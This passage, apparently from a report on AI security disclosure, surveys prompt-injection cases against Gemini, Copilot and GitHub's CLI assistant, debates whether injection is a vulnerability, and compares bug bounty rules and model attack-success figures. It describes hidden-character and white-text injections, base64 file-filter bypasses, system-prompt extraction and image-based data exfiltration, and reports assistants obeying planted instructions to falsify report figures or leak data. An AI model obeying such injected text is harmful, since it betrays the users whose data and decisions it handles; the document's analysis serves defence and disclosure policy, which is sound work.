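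A few months later FireTail tested a related trick that hides the instructions behind an emoji. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 Emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reports that the trick worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, Meta's assistant and DeepSeek.

An earlier attack that Microsoft did treat as a vulnerability also used invisible characters. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot fetch other private messages without asking, and how invisible characters then helped to carry the data out. Rehberger reported the full attack in February 2024. It used the same characters as Markopoulos's invitation, but Rehberger could show that it stole email.

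### Russell's four Copilot reports

In early January 2026 the security engineer John Russell published four problems in Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. TecnetOne, an IT company, groups them under three points on its blog:

- Direct and indirect injection could make Copilot reveal its system prompt.
- Copilot refuses some types of file, but Russell got around this with base64, a way of writing any file as ordinary characters. Copilot accepted the result as plain text, and the original file could then be rebuilt inside the session.
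- Copilot would run commands in the isolated Linux environment that it uses for code.

Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026). According to TecnetOne, Microsoft did so because the behaviour crossed no boundary the company had defined, its effects stayed within the user's own session, and nobody gained data or privileges they lacked before.

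Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, so the fault lay in how Microsoft checked them, not in an unavoidable limit of language models. This is a good answer to the commentators who had defended Copilot by saying that all models confuse instructions with data, but it doesn't address Microsoft's own argument. Claude's refusal shows that Copilot could be stricter, but it doesn't show that anyone is harmed when Copilot isn't.

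According to TecnetOne's summary of OWASP's position, exposing a system prompt is not a vulnerability by itself. Attackers can work out many of the rules anyway by watching how the assistant answers. The exposure becomes a vulnerability if the prompt contains secrets, or if the product relies on the prompt to enforce permissions. TecnetOne mentions no secret in Copilot's leaked prompt.

The upload trick gets past a restriction, but it only places a file the user already had in an environment meant to contain whatever runs there. The commands are similar, since the environment exists to run code. They would matter if they reached anything outside it. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (July 2026) showed a malicious document reaching outside the environment, and Microsoft fixed the underlying flaw under a CVE number.

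### Where each ground for refusal holds

Companies that turn down reports of this kind mostly rely on four grounds, and none of them fits both cases equally well.

| Ground | Gemini and invisible text | Russell's Copilot reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody crossed a security boundary | Doubtful, because a stranger controls what someone else's assistant tells them | Holds on the published details |
| Only the attacker is affected | Fails for the invitation | Holds for the uploads and commands, less clearly for indirect injection |
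| The victim has to be persuaded | Holds, though Gemini does part of the persuading | Does not arise |
| Models have a known limitation | Weak, because ordinary code can remove the characters | Fits the leaked system prompt but not the upload filter |

Under the CVE Program's definition, a missing boundary would be enough to decide a case if the company has said what its product guarantees. If Google guarantees only that Gemini will pass on whatever an invitation contains, Markopoulos didn't break that guarantee. If users can rely on Gemini to identify a meeting's organiser, then a stranger altered that information, which is a loss of integrity. Google didn't address what Gemini guarantees in its answer.

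Microsoft's case is least certain for Russell's indirect injection, because someone other than the user could have written the document that Copilot read. But if the system prompt appears only in the victim's chat, that person wouldn't see it. The attack would also need a way to send the prompt out, and TecnetOne doesn't describe one.

A flaw that requires persuading a victim is usually less severe, but it is still a flaw. Under CVSS, requiring one click would have lowered EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 8.2. Some attacks also produce false output that does harm before anyone is deceived. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that make Copilot quietly change the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, which can then affect the next document. Microsoft tried twice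 to fix this but did not close the underlying flaw. Like Markopoulos's invitation, the attack corrupts what an assistant writes, but here the corrupted text stays in the file and can spread to others.

The appeal to a known limitation is the weakest of the four because it explains why an injection succeeded but not why the product let it do damage. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes injected text that made GitHub's command-line assistant download and run a malicious program without the user's approval. GitHub confirmed the findings but rejected the report as "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". Running an attacker's program on a user's computer crosses a security boundary by almost any definition, even if the company already knew it could happen.

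GitHub may have chosen its label partly because it lacked a better one. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often involve systems that behave differently from one run to the next and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify and repair. These difficulties are a reason to ask a researcher how often an attack works, but they don't justify ignoring an attack that the company has reproduced.

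### A false security alert in Gemini's summaries

Two months before FireTail's report, Google had responded differently to an attack that also relied on persuasion. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes the attack, which a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI products. The attacker sends an email containing instructions in white or zero-size letters, presented as a message from an administrator. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini adds a warning that their Gmail password has been stolen and gives a phone number that reaches the attacker.

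The email needs no link or attachment, so spam filters have little to flag. 0DIN rated the risk moderate because the recipient has to ask for a summary and then believe it. A journalist whose article appeared in Startup Daily repeated the attack and got Gemini to include a link to a phishing site.

Google said it was strengthening its defences, had seen no sign of real attacks, and planned to build more protection against injection into Gemini itself later that year, according to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025). Yet the harm was of the same kind as in Markopoulos's demonstrations, because a stranger put a lie into Gemini's answer and the victim had to act on it for the attack to work.

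Google has not explained the difference. It may be smaller than it looks, because a company can promise to improve its defences without calling the problem a vulnerability. Google could work on making Gemini generally more resistant to injection and still reject a request to remove one set of characters. But Figueroa's first recommendation was to strip invisible text before it reaches the model, and a filter that did this could easily have covered tag characters.

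Figueroa also suggested flagging any summary that contains phone numbers, web addresses or urgent security language. This would catch the false alert, but it would also flag accurate summaries of genuine bank messages.

### Thacker and Miessler on what the bug is

Joseph Thacker, who reports flaws in AI products for bounties, thinks many of these disputes begin with the title of the bug report. *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* estimates that in about 95 per cent of cases the injection only delivers the attack, and the bug is whatever the product then allows the model to do. The percentage is a rule of thumb, since Thacker did not count cases.

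To make the point, Thacker imagines an assistant that reads email, rather like those belonging to Ines. An attacker sends nearly the same message three times, each time asking for a summary of the victim's mail that includes a login code. Only the way out changes:

| How the code gets out | Thacker's repair |
|---|---|
| The browser loads an image in the summary | Ask before loading outside material, or allow images only from a few trusted domains |
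| The assistant sends an email | Have the user approve every outgoing message |
| The assistant opens a web page | Forbid web requests, ask first, or open only addresses that the user supplied |

Fixing one route leaves the other two open, but if all three reports have "prompt injection" in the title, the staff who sort them may close two as duplicates. Thacker says this has happened and cost bug hunters money. The advice is to name the route in the title instead, for example "unauthorised email sending via AI agent".

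Thacker allows for exceptions, such as a tool that reads security logs and decides which events should raise an alarm. An attacker who can write to the logs might insert text that makes the tool ignore a break-in. The harm then comes from the tool's decision itself, so there is no later step to restrict. A person could check every event, but then the tool would have no purpose. In such cases, Thacker accepts that the injection is itself the vulnerability.

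This exception probably covers more than 5% of the products in use. Gemini's false account of a meeting and the score in David C's recruiter example have much the same structure. A user can open the calendar and check, but people ask an assistant about their day to avoid doing that.

Daniel Miessler, a security writer and a friend of Thacker's, thinks injection is always a vulnerability. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) compares a product that uses a language model to the Pope, who has to walk among crowds. Being close to thousands of strangers is a weakness in the Pope's security even if the job requires it, and calling it a weakness encourages people to look for alternatives, such as a body double. Miessler argues that engineers who accept injection as a given will stop looking for designs that separate instructions from data.

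Miessler also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which has its own CWE type even though the damage depends on what the database holds. Both attacks work because the system, whether a database or a language model, treats an outsider's text as instructions. Miessler therefore sees no consistent way to call SQL injection a vulnerability and deny that prompt injection is one.

The comparison with SQL injection works better for a type of weakness than for an individual report. A SQL injection report identifies a particular query that a developer can repair. A report that a model sometimes obeys text in an email would apply to nearly every assistant on the market and gives the company little to act on. Miessler largely concedes this in a note. Bounty programmes deal with specific, acute problems, so they can reasonably ask for an attack and its impact, while a company's own security engineers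 have to consider the overall risk.

Their disagreement still affects who has to fix the problem. Thacker would count the three email attacks as three bugs for the people who build the assistant, possibly in different teams. Miessler would say they also reveal one weakness that the model's maker should try to reduce and the product's designers should plan around. The maker could fairly treat the second and third reports as duplicates, but the product team would have to handle each one, because fixing the first would leave the other two routes open.

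Thacker's approach would send the report about Markopoulos's invitation to the people who connect Gemini to the calendar. They could strip the hidden characters, or have ordinary code display the organiser from the calendar's own records. Miessler's approach would also involve the people who train Gemini, who could make it less likely to treat an event's title as evidence of who sent it.

### Why the NCSC expects no complete cure

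David C's post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre appeared in December 2025, two weeks after Miessler's. David C calls prompt injection a new class of vulnerability, as Miessler would, but warns that comparing it to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because databases already handle commands and data differently. Some ARM processors enforce a similar distinction to prevent memory errors, by tagging each piece of memory with its purpose. Language models don't distinguish commands from data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely.

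Lists of forbidden phrases don't help much, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop injection. Training a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes attacks harder and is worth doing. Developers have to manage the remaining risk in the design. They should assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, and ask how bad that would be. If the harm would be unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong technology to use.

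The post also recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. David C's remedies are thus similar to Thacker's.

SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their software, because prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection.

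### What Anthropic's system cards measure

Since then, models have become much better at resisting injection. The most detailed figures come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with each new model to describe its testing. VentureBeat took its figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) took its figures from the June card for Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechFeed cover the later Opus 5.

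| Model and test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Fable 5, coding, attacker adapts to failures | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
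| Opus 5, browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Results on the Gray Swan benchmark are the easiest to compare between models. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. It has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, in which a model writes code, calls tools or operates a graphical interface. It replaced an older test because Claude models resisted nearly every attack in that test. Mythos 5.1, a later model, is Anthropic's most robust yet on the new benchmark.

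The number of attempts matters a great deal. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries against Opus 4.8 would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁵ ≈ 7.2%

whereas the measured figure was 5.5 per cent. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the formula predicts near-certain success long before the 200th attempt, but about a fifth of the attacks still failed. The attempts are evidently not independent. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist repeated tries, so an estimate based on the formula, like the one for an attacker who emails 300 employees, may be too high.

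None of the attacks on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded, which is impressive, but the test covered only 129 scenarios. If those were a random selection of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. They are not a random selection, because real attackers can study the product and invent attacks the testers did not think of.

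Results also depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding environment but failed to resist most in a graphical interface. Reco, a security company, planted a fake internal note in a customer's record and had Anthropic's Fable work on the record as a sales agent. Although the system prompt prohibited the model from following instructions inside records, it followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals. One successful attack isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that a low attack success rate on a benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in a particular product.

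These figures weaken the excuse that every model has the same limitation. If an attack works on a company's assistant but a rival's model nearly always resists it, the company has chosen to accept that weakness, or at least can now choose not to. The figures are consistent with David C's expectation that attacks would become less likely. A success rate of 2 per cent after 15 tries would still be far too high for an assistant that could empty a bank account, unless something outside the model prevented it from doing so.

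### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

In Europe, a company's own definition of a vulnerability is no longer the only one that matters. The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including servers that a product needs to work. It may not cover services that people use only through a website.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Its definition of a cyber threat comes from an earlier EU law and includes anything that could harm the system, its users or other people. Neither definition requires an attacker to cross a boundary that the manufacturer has named. A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions could plausibly count as a susceptibility, and because the definition covers harm to users, "only social engineering" is a weaker defence.

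The duty to report, which has applied since 11 September 2026, is much narrower. It covers vulnerabilities that someone is actively exploiting, which means that the manufacturer has reliable evidence of a malicious actor using one in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger it, so Google would not have had to report Markopoulos's findings, nor Microsoft Russell's. Once the duty applies, the manufacturer has to:

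1. send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
2. follow it within 72 hours with a fuller notification, including any measures that users can take
3. deliver a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available

The reports go through a shared platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. The timetable for severe security incidents is similar, with the final report due within a month. A company that counts as a manufacturer under the Act would probably now have to report an unauthorised release like Cline's.

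From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an attacker could use effectively under practical conditions. A company that now rejects a report as a "known issue" may then need a better reason, because knowing about the flaw would count against it.

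The Act never mentions prompt injection. David C's post is official guidance on the subject from a British government agency, and it links its recommendations to ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical specification for securing AI systems. But the post does not discuss the Act and has no legal force in the EU. Manufacturers therefore have 24 hours to decide for themselves whether they must report an injection that someone is exploiting.

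## How bug bounty programmes decide what to pay

Each company's bug bounty rules determine whether someone who finds a flaw gets paid. A legal duty to report an attack doesn't affect that decision. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish their rules, and none of the four public programmes described here pays for a jailbreak in the user's own chat. The companies differ on how much to pay for attacks that steal data, how often an attack has to work, and whether making an assistant lie to someone is enough to earn a payment.

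### Microsoft's prices depend on the label

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot, which people use with a personal account in a browser, in Windows or on a phone. Its product list omits Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant that EchoLeak attacked. Awards normally range from $100 to $30,000, depending on the severity of the flaw, its type, and how complete the report is.

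Microsoft takes the severity from a separate classification for AI systems. Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction from them. If the user has to click at least once, the rating drops to Important. These are the maximum awards for the types of flaw that matter most here:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
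|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| SQL or command injection, improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| XSS | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

"Inference manipulation" is Microsoft's term for attacks that change a model's response without changing the model, and it includes prompt injection. Under that label, an injection that silently copies someone's chats is worth at most $8,000, the same as XSS. But if a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest. The stolen chats might also count as information disclosure, and an injection that made Copilot's servers run an attacker's program might count as code injection. Microsoft does not explain when an injection also fits another category, so following Thacker's advice to name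 the route in the report's title could be worth as much as $22,000.

An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount. A complete report of a Moderate inference manipulation can therefore earn up to $1,000, more than the $800 maximum for an incomplete report of a Critical one.

Microsoft normally pays nothing for injections that affect only the attacker, for leaks of the system prompt, or for a model that only simulates running code. These exclusions would cover most of what Russell reported. Microsoft may also refuse to pay for any pattern of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", an exclusion that is harder to predict. It has several research projects on general defences against prompt injection, so if it read this exclusion broadly, it could reject even a zero-click leak. A report outside this programme's scope may still earn something under Microsoft's standard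 award policy.

### Google's prices depend on what the attack does

Google launched a separate bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three product tiers. The flagship tier covers the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications. The standard tier covers AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the secondary Workspace applications, and the third tier covers most other AI features.

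Google pays the most for attacks that change a victim's account or data, which it calls rogue actions. These earn up to $20,000 in flagship products and $15,000 in standard ones. Attacks that steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and $10,000 in the third tier. Bonuses for exceptional reports can raise the total to $30,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

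SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are outside the scope of Google's AI bounty programme, which seems to contradict Google's own examples of what it will pay for. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists among them an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The likeliest explanation is that Google pays for what an injection makes the product do, and treats an injection that only changes the model's words as a content issue. If so, a user's direct injection in their own chat would earn nothing. Google asks people to report content issues through each product's feedback function.

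Google pays for attacks that help with phishing only if the attacker injects HTML that persists on a Google-branded site, reaches other users and carries no warning that a user wrote it. Google must also find the attack convincing. The maximum award is $5,000, according to Expert Insights.

Before October 2025, Google handled AI reports under its rules for abuse. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often part of a useful feature and needs safeguards against misuse. Indirect injection fits both descriptions. An assistant has to read strangers' email to be useful, but an image that sends the mailbox's contents to a stranger is a loophole. A single panel now considers each report under both sets of prices and pays the higher amount, so researchers no longer have to guess which argument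 will earn more. Google appears not to have changed the AI programme's rules since.

### OpenAI's safety and security programmes

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that could cause real harm even if they do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The first problem it lists is indirect prompt injection. To qualify, an attacker's text must hijack a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50 per cent of the time.

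The top award in OpenAI's abuse and safety bug bounty programme is $7,500, for a researcher who reports a severe problem, can reproduce it consistently and suggests a fix, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

OpenAI's older programme for security vulnerabilities pays much more. In 2025, *Security on the path to AGI* announced a rise in the programme's maximum award from $20,000 to $100,000. OpenAI raised most of the other awards in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

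OpenAI's staff can move a report between its safety and security programmes, which could change the payout for a prompt injection at least fourfold. Radware's ZombieAgent attack, for example, could fit either programme. It made ChatGPT obey instructions in a stranger's email, which would suit the safety programme, but it also got past OpenAI's restrictions on web addresses, which looks like an ordinary security flaw. OpenAI says only that the choice depends on scope and on which team is responsible.

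OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company pays for some of them privately. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a "universal" jailbreak in biology to $50,000. A researcher earns it by defeating a fixed set of tests of the model's safeguards against biological misuse. Such a jailbreak crosses no security boundary, yet the reward is more than six times the public programme's top award for hijacking someone's agent. OpenAI evidently considers some jailbreaks harmful, even though it excludes them from the public programme.

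### Anthropic pays for flaws in code

The current policy of Anthropic's public bounty programme dates from 7 May 2026. That day, Anthropic closed an earlier disclosure programme to new reports and sent researchers to the bounty programme (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic limits its bug bounty programme to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, and excludes "issues related to model content and responses". According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, people can report jailbreaks by email or apply to a separate scheme that requires a non-disclosure agreement. The public policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so researchers have to work out whether an agent obeying a stranger's email counts as a flaw in Anthropic's code or a bad response from its model.

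The policy also gives no price list. Anthropic scored Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review with CVSS, but the policy does not tie awards to CVSS scores. It does let Anthropic, at its discretion, pay a flat $100 for reports that lead the company to describe a risk in its documentation. Anthropic paid $100 for Guan's report, which led to such a change, but it did so before this version of the policy, so the match may be a coincidence. Today, the report would also count as "non-core", because Anthropic puts flaws in GitHub actions in that category unless they affect its core assets.

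Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can let it edit files without asking each time, and other programs on the computer may then run those files. Under its rules, Anthropic holds the user responsible for this and does not consider it a vulnerability. Amazon, by contrast, published a security bulletin about a similar problem in its coding tool Kiro. The cases differ if the Claude Code user chose the riskier setting, but an attacker who can place instructions in a project could do similar damage in both.

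### One email with five outcomes

Suppose that all four companies sell an assistant that can read email, display links and images, and unlock the owner's front door. A stranger writes an email with hidden instructions, which could have any of these outcomes:

- The stranger tries the email on their own assistant, which replies rudely.
- Ines's assistant warns her that her bank account is blocked and gives her the stranger's phone number.
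- Ines's assistant shows her a link whose address contains a login code from her mailbox, and she clicks it.
- Ines's assistant puts the code in the address of an image, which her browser loads automatically.
- Ines's assistant unlocks her front door.

The programmes' rules imply roughly the following awards:

| Outcome | Microsoft | Google (flagship) | OpenAI (safety programme) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
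| Rude reply to the stranger | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| False warning to Ines | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Unclear | Probably nothing |
| Leak after a click | Up to $4,000, or $6,000 as information disclosure | Up to $15,000 | Up to $7,500 if it works half the time | Unclear |
| Leak without a click | Up to $8,000, or $12,000 as information disclosure | Up to $15,000 | Up to $7,500 if it works half the time | Unclear |
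| Unlocked door | Up to $8,000, perhaps more under another label | Up to $20,000 | Up to $7,500 if it works half the time | Unclear |

The false warning could cost Ines her savings, but it is hard to fit into any of the programmes. Microsoft's severity classification lists attacks that only influence what the model writes but gives them no severity rating, and the Copilot programme pays only for flaws rated Moderate or higher. Microsoft might instead investigate the warning as a content issue, but its category for false content covers deceiving the public, and this warning deceives one person. The warning would not meet Google's conditions for phishing, which require HTML that persists and reaches other users, because it is a line of text in one person's summary. Google had refused FireTail's report about false calendar details on similar grounds a few weeks before its programme opened. Anthropic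 excludes both model responses and phishing.

OpenAI is the most likely to pay for the false warning. Giving a false warning isn't clearly a "harmful action" by an agent, but OpenAI will also consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A researcher could argue that the phone number leads directly to fraud and that ordinary code could flag any phone number that comes from an email, but OpenAI would decide whether the flaw qualifies.

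Microsoft halves its award if the attack requires a click. Google's published maximum is the same with or without a click, but Google pays for leaks that happen without the user's approval, and it could argue that Ines approved this one by clicking. That would be a poor argument, since she couldn't have known that the address contained her login code.

Microsoft does not say whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. It scored EchoLeak as needing none, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question. 0DIN has a separate grade for such cases, which Eddings describes as a "passive trigger", where the victim does something routine such as opening a file. 0DIN rates these attacks below zero-click attacks but above those where the attacker must talk the victim into a particular step.

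Google's position on the unlocked door is the clearest, because Google uses it as an example. Microsoft would pay only if it regarded unlocking a door as a privileged action, which it probably would. Anthropic's decision would depend largely on whether the software was supposed to ask Ines before opening the door. If it was, and the email got around that check, the code has a flaw. If she had allowed the assistant to open the door without asking, Anthropic might hold her responsible, as it does with users who let Claude Code edit files freely.

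### Why OpenAI wants attacks that work half the time

An attack that works 8 per cent of the time falls far short of OpenAI's threshold. If an attacker sends it to 50 people, and each person's assistant reads it once, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 98%

On average, four of the 50 people would lose data. An attacker who sent nine emails to one person would have a better than even chance of getting their data.

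These figures assume that each attempt is independent. The calculation still holds for 50 people chosen at random, even if their mailboxes and questions differ, as long as the success rate averages 8 per cent across them. A shared defence could invalidate it, because a spam filter that learned to recognise the email might stop all 50 copies. Even so, an attacker with a long mailing list can benefit from a much lower success rate than OpenAI requires.

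The best argument for a threshold is that reports are hard to check. Brown and Jaycox (2024) describe the problem at Google in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. When staff try a reported attack and it fails, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. A video of a successful attack doesn't always help, because related models respond differently and an update can make a problem disappear and come back.

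By the same calculation as before, an unreliable attack takes many tries to confirm. The second column gives the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once:

| Success rate | Tries needed to see it work | Chance of at least one victim among 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Almost 100% |
| 8% | 36 | 98% |
| 1% | 299 | 39% |

Engineers testing a repair also need more runs when an attack rarely succeeds. Five failures in a row are good evidence that an attack with a 50 per cent success rate no longer works as it did, but for an attack with an 8 per cent success rate, they need 36. If the repair only halves that rate to 4 per cent, they need roughly 550 runs before the change and another 550 after it to detect the difference reliably. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI now pays more for high-quality reports, partly because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate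 the bug and see when someone can exploit it.

Companies also have more reports to check than they used to. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting product reports in a separate programme for its open-source software. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) attributes the pause to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid according to Google. GitHub split its programme into a public and a private part in July after a similar flood (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Neither change was aimed at prompt injection in particular, but a prompt injection that works only some of the time is especially hard to distinguish from an invented one.

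Automation can also reduce the work of reproducing an attack. OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, and a script can run an attack 36 times without much trouble. Someone has to write the test, and each run may need a fresh account and mailbox, but that work is a weak reason to reject an attack that would probably succeed against at least one of 50 people.

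OpenAI's announcement also gives no minimum number of tries for meeting its threshold. In a test of ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 40 per cent would have more than a one-in-three chance of at least five successes. A researcher could repeat such a test a few times and choose the best result.

A fairer rule might measure the model and the software around it separately. The success rate of a leak is roughly

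p = a × b

where a is the chance that the model follows the injected text, and b is the chance that the data gets out once it has. In many of the leaks through images, b was close to 1. An engineer could check that without any injection, by feeding the product the model's output by hand. The missing control is then as reproducible as any other software bug, even if a is only 8 per cent. This matters more as models improve, because a better model lowers a and can push an attack below the threshold while the way out stays open. OpenAI's practice of moving reports between programmes might allow for this, but only if the researcher proves the two parts separately and the staff recognise the difference.

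### How the rules have changed since 2023

Microsoft published its first severity classification for AI systems in August 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* called the relevant vulnerability type "command injection". Adding text to a prompt counted as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Attacks that affected only the attacker were already out of scope.

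Microsoft's current classification uses the name "prompt injection" and is stricter, because the unintended output must result in a specific security impact. In 2023 Microsoft assigned a higher severity to a manipulated response if other users saw it or if someone used it to make decisions affecting them. Ines's false warning would have fitted that description, but Microsoft now reserves its Critical and Important ratings for stolen data and privileged actions. In 2023 Microsoft also listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how sensitive the prompt was. It no longer considers this a vulnerability.

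Microsoft has made the programme more generous in other ways since launching it in October 2023. It raised the awards in November 2024 and began paying for flaws rated Moderate in February 2025.

Google (2023) announced its first criteria for AI bugs two weeks after Microsoft launched its bounty. Google accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. Leaks of a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information, and jailbreaks in the user's own session were out of scope. Google also accepted injections into tools whose output was used to make decisions directly affecting the victim. This rule would have covered a hidden sentence in a CV if the recruiter used a Google product and another candidate lost an interview as a result. SecurityWeek's account of Google's 2025 categories includes no equivalent rule.

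Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for leaving out jailbreaks. The harm is hard to assess when it stays in the user's own session. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google rewards only the first person to report a bug. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible. The last two reasons also apply to indirect injection. Google avoids the problem by paying for the effect of an injection, which is much easier to compare between reports than its wording.

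Both companies now judge reports more by what happened to another person's data or account than by whether text changed a model's behaviour. This makes the rules easier to apply to leaks and unauthorised actions, but injections that cause harm through a false answer are less likely to qualify.

### What 264 AI companies will accept

These four companies have unusually detailed rules. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* looked at 264 companies from Gartner's lists of AI products and found no public way to report a vulnerability at 36 per cent of them. About 40 per cent ran a bug bounty programme, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

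The researchers then counted which types of flaw the policies accepted:

| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The ten-to-four split on prompt injection is less informative than it looks, because only 14 of the policies took a position and companies use the term differently. For example, a policy that includes prompt injection only if it harms another user would pay for the same attacks as one that excludes it unless it harms another user, but the two would be counted on opposite sides. Nine policies accept attacks on data and none exclude them, which may be a better guide to what a researcher can expect if an injection leaks someone's email.

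The most common reason companies gave for their exclusions was a lack of demonstrated impact, cited by eight. Seven said that the behaviour was normal for a model, and five said that the problem could not be reproduced. Meta, for example, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold is a more precise version of this existing objection.

Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious traditional vulnerabilities. Microsoft's current reward table has the same pattern, with code injection at the top and inference manipulation near the bottom.

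The researchers compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most of the incidents involved content safety, which the policies often exclude. They conclude that the policies have not kept up with the incidents that occur. Part of the gap is deliberate, however, because companies such as Google send content issues to other channels. The study covers policy changes up to August 2025, so it predates Google's separate AI programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

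### How much Google has paid

In the first year after Google announced rewards for AI bugs, it received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, according to Brown and Jaycox. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate in Google's other programmes. By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 in total for AI bugs.

Most of the increase probably came from a single event. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only gathering in Tokyo in April 2025, where researchers filed more than 70 reports on AI products and earned over $400,000. That is about $5,700 per report, compared with roughly $360 in the first year. The first-year and Tokyo rewards add up to slightly more than Google's published total, so Google may not have counted all the rewards the same way. The figures still suggest that researchers who submitted AI reports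 through the public channel earned little.

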